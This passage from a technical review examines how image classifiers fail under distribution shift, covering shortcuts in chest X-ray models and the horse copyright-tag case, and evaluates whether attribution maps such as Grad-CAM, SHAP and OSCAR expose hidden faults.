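| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects in photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
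| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The most striking result came from models that had learned from four X-ray collections to tell patients with any abnormal finding from those with none, and were tested on images from a fifth. Across all the test images, models with better standard scores also got better results. But this relationship reversed in two subsets. The correlation was −0.99 in a subset of 30,000 images and also negative in a subset of 55,000, for which the paper gives −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another.

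Salaudeen and colleagues used rank correlation to check whether a few extreme models had produced the reversals, and concluded that their findings held. But for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation (last column) is positive, so those two reversals seem to depend on how far apart some models' scores are.

### Is such a subset too easy to find?

A program that searches tens of thousands of images for an odd pattern will usually find one. Suppose two models have accuracies of 90% and 80% on 10,000 images, and their errors are unrelated. Only the better model is right on 1,800 of the images, and only the worse one is right on 800. If we remove 1,001 of the 1,800, the worse model has the higher accuracy on the remaining 8,999. This subset holds 90% of the data, but the result reveals nothing about either model because the images were selected to produce it.

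As the study's most important control, Salaudeen and colleagues searched with 60% of their models, used another 20% to choose the settings, and computed the reported correlations on the last 20%. If the search had only exploited coincidences in the first group's errors, the subset would behave like a random one for new models, and the correlation would be positive again. It stayed negative for the new models. On the X-rays, it was weaker but still negative when the new models came from different design families, such as transformers instead of ResNets.

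Two other controls used subsets of the same size chosen in other ways. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so taking fewer images doesn't cause the reversal. To check that the program had not simply collected hard or mislabelled images, the researchers took those that the most models got wrong:

| X-rays in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
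| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Difficulty alone doesn't reproduce the OODSelect results, but the control is weaker at ruling out wrong labels. In a two-class task, a model that recognises the disease correctly is marked wrong on every mislabelled image, so better models score worse on these images. OODSelect searches for this pattern, so the −0.44 at 7,500 images may partly reflect wrong labels. Some mislabelled X-rays could have entered the selected subsets even though the most misclassified images as a group behave differently.

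The size of the subsets can also mislead. In the example with two models, both are right on 7,200 of the 8,999 images, so these images don't affect which model wins. A subset of 55,000 X-rays can likewise contain many images on which the models hardly differ. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news article, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a negative correlation over a subset doesn't show that the best model is the worst one there, let alone that it fails on every patient in it.

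It is unclear what the images in a subset have in common. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, which suggests some structure. In the large X-ray subset, 68% of the images carried the label "pleural other", a group of conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of all the test images. The share of images without any finding was almost the same in both (39% and 38%), so the program had not just picked one class. But a seven-point difference does little to describe 55,000 X-rays. A language model's descriptions of the photograph subsets, such as "frost" and "motion blur", were inconsistent. The researchers tested the subsets on new models but not on new images, so they have no rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs to one.

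OODSelect provides good evidence that many models share errors that the average hides, but testers still have to work out the conditions under which most of these errors occur. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of averaging. Their later wording in the conference proceedings abstract, "can be", fits this evidence better.

### When the line bends or reverses

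Two studies identify conditions under which better standard scores stop being a good sign. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, changed only how common each subgroup was. In their main set-up, about 90% of the training images came from a majority subgroup, such as cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and 10% from a minority in which the setting was reversed. The shifted test set contained equal numbers of both. The two scores are then

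$$\text{standard}=0.9M+0.1m,\qquad \text{shifted}=0.5M+0.5m,$$

where M is the accuracy on the majority and m the accuracy on the minority. Suppose one model has M = 90% and m = 60%, and another has M = 96% and m = 40%. The second has the better standard score, 90.4% against 87%, and the worse shifted score, 68% against 75%.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted M against m. The points formed a curve that they call a moon shape. Along part of it, models that did better on the majority did steadily worse on the minority. The probit scale straightened the curve for the three datasets without a shortcut, as Miller and colleagues would predict, but not for the three with one, which include Waterbirds. When they strengthened the link between the shortcut and the label while keeping the number of training images fixed, the curve bent more, which is good evidence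 that the shortcut causes the bend.

The bend also undermines a method that predicts accuracy on the new images without labels by counting how often pairs of models agree. Models that share a shortcut agree when they are wrong, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

The relation between standard and shifted accuracy can even reverse for a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, then corrupted some of the labels. They trained until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Standard and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as standard accuracy rose.

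Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in which the region of the world partly predicted the label and each label had a 50% chance of corruption. The relation was positive without the corruption, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for instance because training had stopped early. They explain that a network can fit a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the task. Using those details does little harm on similar images but much more when the source changes. A corruption rate of 50% is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that ordinary benchmarks are close to one.

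### Pneumonia and COVID-19 at new hospitals

Medicine supplied the best-known early failures. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They used X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana only for testing. The table gives AUCs:

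| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH gets an AUC of 0.931 on a standard test and 0.815 on the external test. It never reached 0.931 at either hospital alone, although the lower external score is usually read as the model getting worse on data from a new place. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient had the sick patient from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images.

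Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. This shows that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a cue, but not that it did. They found stronger evidence in a controlled experiment, drawing equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and holding the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between them. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the pooled AUC was higher than with equal rates, but the improvement did not carry over to images from Indiana.

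In this case, the problem is visible without data from a third hospital. Scoring the same test images separately by hospital lowers the result from 0.931 to 0.805 for one hospital and 0.733 for the other. The Indiana result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built training sets in which every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection of mostly figures from scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did very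 well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from more similar sources, also did badly on the first set.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause by editing images. Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the collections. Moving the marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used patients' positioning.

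### A lower score without a named cause

Without those edits, many causes could have explained the fall in performance. Other COVID-19 studies report falls that remain largely unexplained. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022), the AUC fell from 0.925 internally to 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* (2023), it fell from 0.952 to 0.859. Five rival methods in that study also did worse on the external images, and the only explanation the paper suggests is a possible mismatch between the datasets.

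A new hospital may have patients with milder disease, different scanners or different rules for deciding who counts as sick. Each can lower the AUC even of a model that looks only at the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested the last of these explanations by counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, and the gap remained. Few studies run such checks. AUC can also drop within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a partly later period.

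### Shortcuts that travel

A steady score at a new site does not prove that the model uses the right evidence, because an external test exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the label changes there. Suppose that at two hospitals staff X-ray 80% of pneumonia patients in bed and 20% of patients without pneumonia. A model that ignores the lungs and detects only whether the patient was in bed has an AUC of 0.80 at both. At a third hospital, where staff X-ray everyone standing up, its AUC is 0.5.

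DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as reliably on external images as on internal ones. If either cue is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of images, a model can use it and still pass an external test. They therefore suspect that shortcuts also produced part of the performance that remained in their external test.

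A pedestrian detector that depends on seeing legs could score as well in a second city as in the first if parked cars hide people's legs about as often in both, however far apart the cities are. The tester needs to test in a place where the suspected cue is often missing or misleading, such as a street lined with parked cars, and to score the people standing behind the cars separately.

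## Whether maps of what the model used reveal hidden faults

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. If a pedestrian detector depends on legs, its map for an ordinary pedestrian should be brightest around the legs. Testers can make these maps from the standard test set, without edited images or data from another city, so the maps seem to be an easy way to find faults that the test score misses.

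### How Grad-CAM and SHAP work

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids into one map in three steps:

1. Choose an output, such as the score y for "dog", and compute its gradient, meaning how much y would change if each cell of each feature map rose slightly.
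2. Average the gradient over the Z cells of each feature map Aᵏ to get one weight per feature map.
3. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative values to zero.

In symbols,

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

If one feature map is active at a person's legs and another is equally active at the head, weights of 0.8 and 0.1 make the final map eight times as bright at the legs as at the head. The map is blurry, often only 14 by 14 cells, but it takes about a tenth of the computing time needed to cover the image patch by patch.

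SHAP comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players. They start from the model's average output, reveal the features one at a time and record how much each changes the expected output. The order matters, so they average over all orders. With M features, and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known, feature i gets

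$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The values add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Calculating them exactly requires testing every combination of features, over a million for an image cut into 20 regions, so software estimates them from a sample of combinations.

The software also has to decide what the model would output for a partly known image. Lundberg and Lee define this as the average over inputs that match the known part. A common simplification fills in the missing part from any input. The choice matters a great deal for the four rules from the two-cue example. For a window that shows a head and legs, where half of all windows contain a pedestrian, the SHAP values of the legs are:

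| Rule | Missing part from matching windows | Missing part from any window |
|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 0.25 | 0 |
| Legs rule | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both-cues rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either-cue rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The original definition gives all four rules the same value because it uses only combinations of cues that the source produces, as Fisher and colleagues' conditional switch does. The simplified version creates heads without legs, so it gives the head rule and the legs rule different values. Neither version distinguishes the both-cues rule from the either-cue rule, which also had equal model reliance.

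### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known success of attribution maps involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes more fully what the maps revealed.

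The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

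The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so using the tag raised a model's test score. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for many years. One faint clue was that the network beat the older model by only one point on horses, compared with an average of 12 points over the 20 categories. But the two models tied on sofas, so the small lead on horses gave little reason to look for a tag.

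Nobody had to suspect the tag beforehand. It was small, visible and obviously irrelevant, so a person who looked at the map could see the problem at once. The two edits then confirmed it.

Looking through maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar maps from a whole dataset. It found four groups for horses: one highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 categories by eye. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

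### Looking for an unknown fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps would help someone who did not know what to look for. In one task, models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers added a hospital's text tag to the training images of the pre-puberty stage, so that a model could recognise that stage by the tag. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

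The test of whether a model had learned a cue was to add the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and count how often its answer switched to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then made maps for tagged images with four methods based on gradients and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones:

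| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty models marked the tag, but so did those of the sound models. On the dog photographs, the sound model's plain gradient maps came closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's did. A tester who relied on these maps could easily reject a sound model. The score used to compare maps may exaggerate the resemblance, since it rates two mostly dark maps as similar even if their bright spots are in different places.

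A tester who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backprop, so the fault was hard to see. With the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not alert a tester either. The low similarity alone doesn't prove this, because it means the maps did differ. But the conclusion is probably right, because the maps of two sound models may differ as much, and a tester with a single model has no other maps to compare.

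All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur. A map shows which part of an image the model used, but not which property of that part. The same limitation applies to the network that told stars from moons by position, because its map would probably highlight the star whether the network used shape, size or position.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Some saw only the predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The median ratings of the faulty model were:

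| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations seem to have made people a little warier, but only concept scores led people to clearly reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example images, so the user has to think of the concept first.

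The experiments did not include Grad-CAM or SHAP, so the results may not apply to them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

In a small experiment, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep, but not on the pictures of cows. The model often mistook sheep without a square for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such error mainly highlighted the sheep. Even a better method of this kind could not have marked the square, because the test picture didn't have one.

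Similarly, if a detector misses a man behind a parked car because his legs are hidden, no map of that picture can highlight the legs. To find the fault, the tester would have to look at maps of people the detector found. Bacha and George instead searched for the training images that had most influenced the error, and mapped the regions responsible for that influence. These maps did highlight the red square.

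### Can a map flag a wrong X-ray reading?

Hospitals could use attribution maps more modestly, by showing one beside each prediction. A doctor might then notice that the model used the wrong part of the image and distrust that prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, published in November 2026, tests whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this.

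The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH X-rays. They tested both models on other NIH images and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model decided whether each of up to 12 conditions was present, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. When a model reported a condition, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

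For each decision they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total brightness, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. The researchers then computed an AUC for error detection, which is the chance that a correct report gets a higher value than a wrong one. They did this for the model's confidence, for E from Grad-CAM maps, and for two combinations. The first combined confidence with how well the model's outputs agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. The second added E to those two measures.

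| Model and site | Confidence | E | Confidence and mirror agreement | The same, with E added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

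Adding E never raised the AUC in the table by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. The same limit held for conditions the models had not reported, where an error means a missed disease.

For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding E made error detection worse. The researchers had fitted the combination on NIH images, where reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so it treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. SHAP maps showed a similar change, with an AUC of 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi, so the reversal was not limited to Grad-CAM.

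The mix of conditions probably explains much of the reversal. At NIH, the median E was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration (hazy patches in the lungs). If a model's reports of enlarged hearts are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, a high E will be associated with errors at the first and with correct reports at the second. This can happen even if E doesn't distinguish wrong reports from correct ones within a single condition. Within single conditions, DenseNet-121's median AUC for E was close to chance, at 0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi.

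When the researchers refitted the combination with labelled images from each site, E still did not help identify wrong reports. It did help find some missed diseases, raising the AUC by 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford. But a hospital that has labelled its own images can use them to correct the model more directly.

Maps could fail to reveal hidden faults because they are inaccurate, and the Grad-CAM maps tested on 520 findings from Stanford were not very accurate. The brightest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Other radiologists, asked to mark a representative point, placed it inside the outlined area in 88.8% of cases.

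A more basic reason also applies to DenseNet-121, which averages its final feature maps and computes each score as a weighted sum of the averages. Before negative values are set to zero, its Grad-CAM map therefore shows how the score, minus a constant, is distributed over the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does in a real case.

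DenseNet-121 found 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one of 121, a worse failure that was unrelated to which parts of the image the model used. It still ranked Stanford patients with and without edema fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. This can happen when scores at a new hospital are lower for everyone. The sick still tend to score higher than the healthy, but hardly anyone reaches the cut-off chosen at the old hospital. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so it cannot reveal this fault. The researchers recommend choosing new cut-offs from a sample of local images.

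### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

A single map says little about whether one prediction is right, but thousands of maps may still show what a model habitually uses. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present a method called OSCAR that looks for such habits. Suppose a tester suspects that a model for hair colour uses signs of a person's sex. OSCAR then works as follows:

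1. Besides the model under audit, train a balanced model for hair colour on data in which hair colour and sex are roughly unrelated. Train a third model to predict sex from the same balanced data.
2. Make an attribution map for every test image with each of the three models.
3. Divide the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions of each map by average brightness.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. Each model now has one list of ranks.
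5. Measure how closely the audited model's list agrees with the sex model's list beyond what the balanced model's list explains.
6. Map how much each region contributes to that agreement.

Step 5 uses a partial correlation. With r for the ordinary correlation between two lists, and A, S and B for the audited, sex and balanced models, it equals

$$\rho=\frac{r_{AS}-r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

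The correction matters because any two models of faces will tend to rank the face above the corners of the picture. If A and S correlate at 0.8, but each correlates at 0.9 with B, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The apparent agreement between A and S then comes only from what both lists share with the balanced model.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had trained on data with strong shortcuts. The face training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They similarly linked sex in the training data to fluid around the lungs for chest X-rays and to Alzheimer's disease for brain scans.

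| Images | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 |

High values alone would prove little, so the researchers also tested weaker shortcuts. They raised the share of exceptions in the face and X-ray training data in steps from 0.5% to 40%. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while accuracy on the worst group rose. This is good evidence that the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut.

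It also distinguishes between using a cue and merely containing information about it. A simple classifier could predict a person's sex from the internal features of the ResNet-50 face model with an AUC of 0.982, but it did almost as well (0.972) on the balanced model. A test for whether a model contains information about sex would have flagged both models.

In the strongest check on the maps, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to sex and increased the influence of those linked to hair colour. With ResNet-50, the face model's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21.1% on average. With InceptionV3 it rose less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. The same intervention made little difference on chest X-rays, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the whole chest and overlap with signs of disease.

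OSCAR requires the tester to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it, so it could not have discovered an unsuspected copyright tag. The images must also line up, which suits cropped faces and X-rays better than street scenes. OSCAR also needs a balanced training set, which nobody can assemble if hair colour and sex always go together in the available data. Where the labels and some exceptions to the pattern do exist, a breakdown of results by group would already show that something is wrong, and OSCAR adds evidence about where in the image the cue lies.

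### One wrong answer and a general habit

The chest X-ray study and OSCAR use attribution maps for different tasks, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the maps are useful. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a text marker in every X-ray and is right for 900 patients and wrong for 100. All 1,000 maps are bright at the marker, so they can't be used to tell the errors from the correct answers, and their AUC for error detection is 0.5. But anyone who looks at the maps together can see that the model relies on the marker.

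Maps that fail to flag individual errors may therefore still expose a systematic fault. The chest X-ray study was not designed to find such faults, and its measure would miss many of them. For example, a model that recognised heart disease by a pacemaker would have maps concentrated on the chest, as a sound model would. OSCAR's success with planted shortcuts also doesn't show that a doctor can trust a particular diagnosis when its map looks sensible.

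The evidence is weaker for shortcuts that nobody suspects. SpRAy exposed the aeroplane padding, which shows that maps can reveal such a shortcut, but participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not clearly reject a faulty model unless they knew what to look for. Whether a person notices a shortcut depends on whether it is visible in the images they examine and looks out of place. A copyright tag in a map for "horse" is easier to notice as a fault than legs in a map for "pedestrian", because legs look reasonable there.

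Maps of several thousand people found by the leg detector could show that it consistently relies on the lower body, but not whether it would still find those people if only their upper bodies were visible. This is because even exact SHAP values are the same for a rule that needs both cues and a rule that needs either one. To find out, the tester would have to cover the legs and run the detector again.
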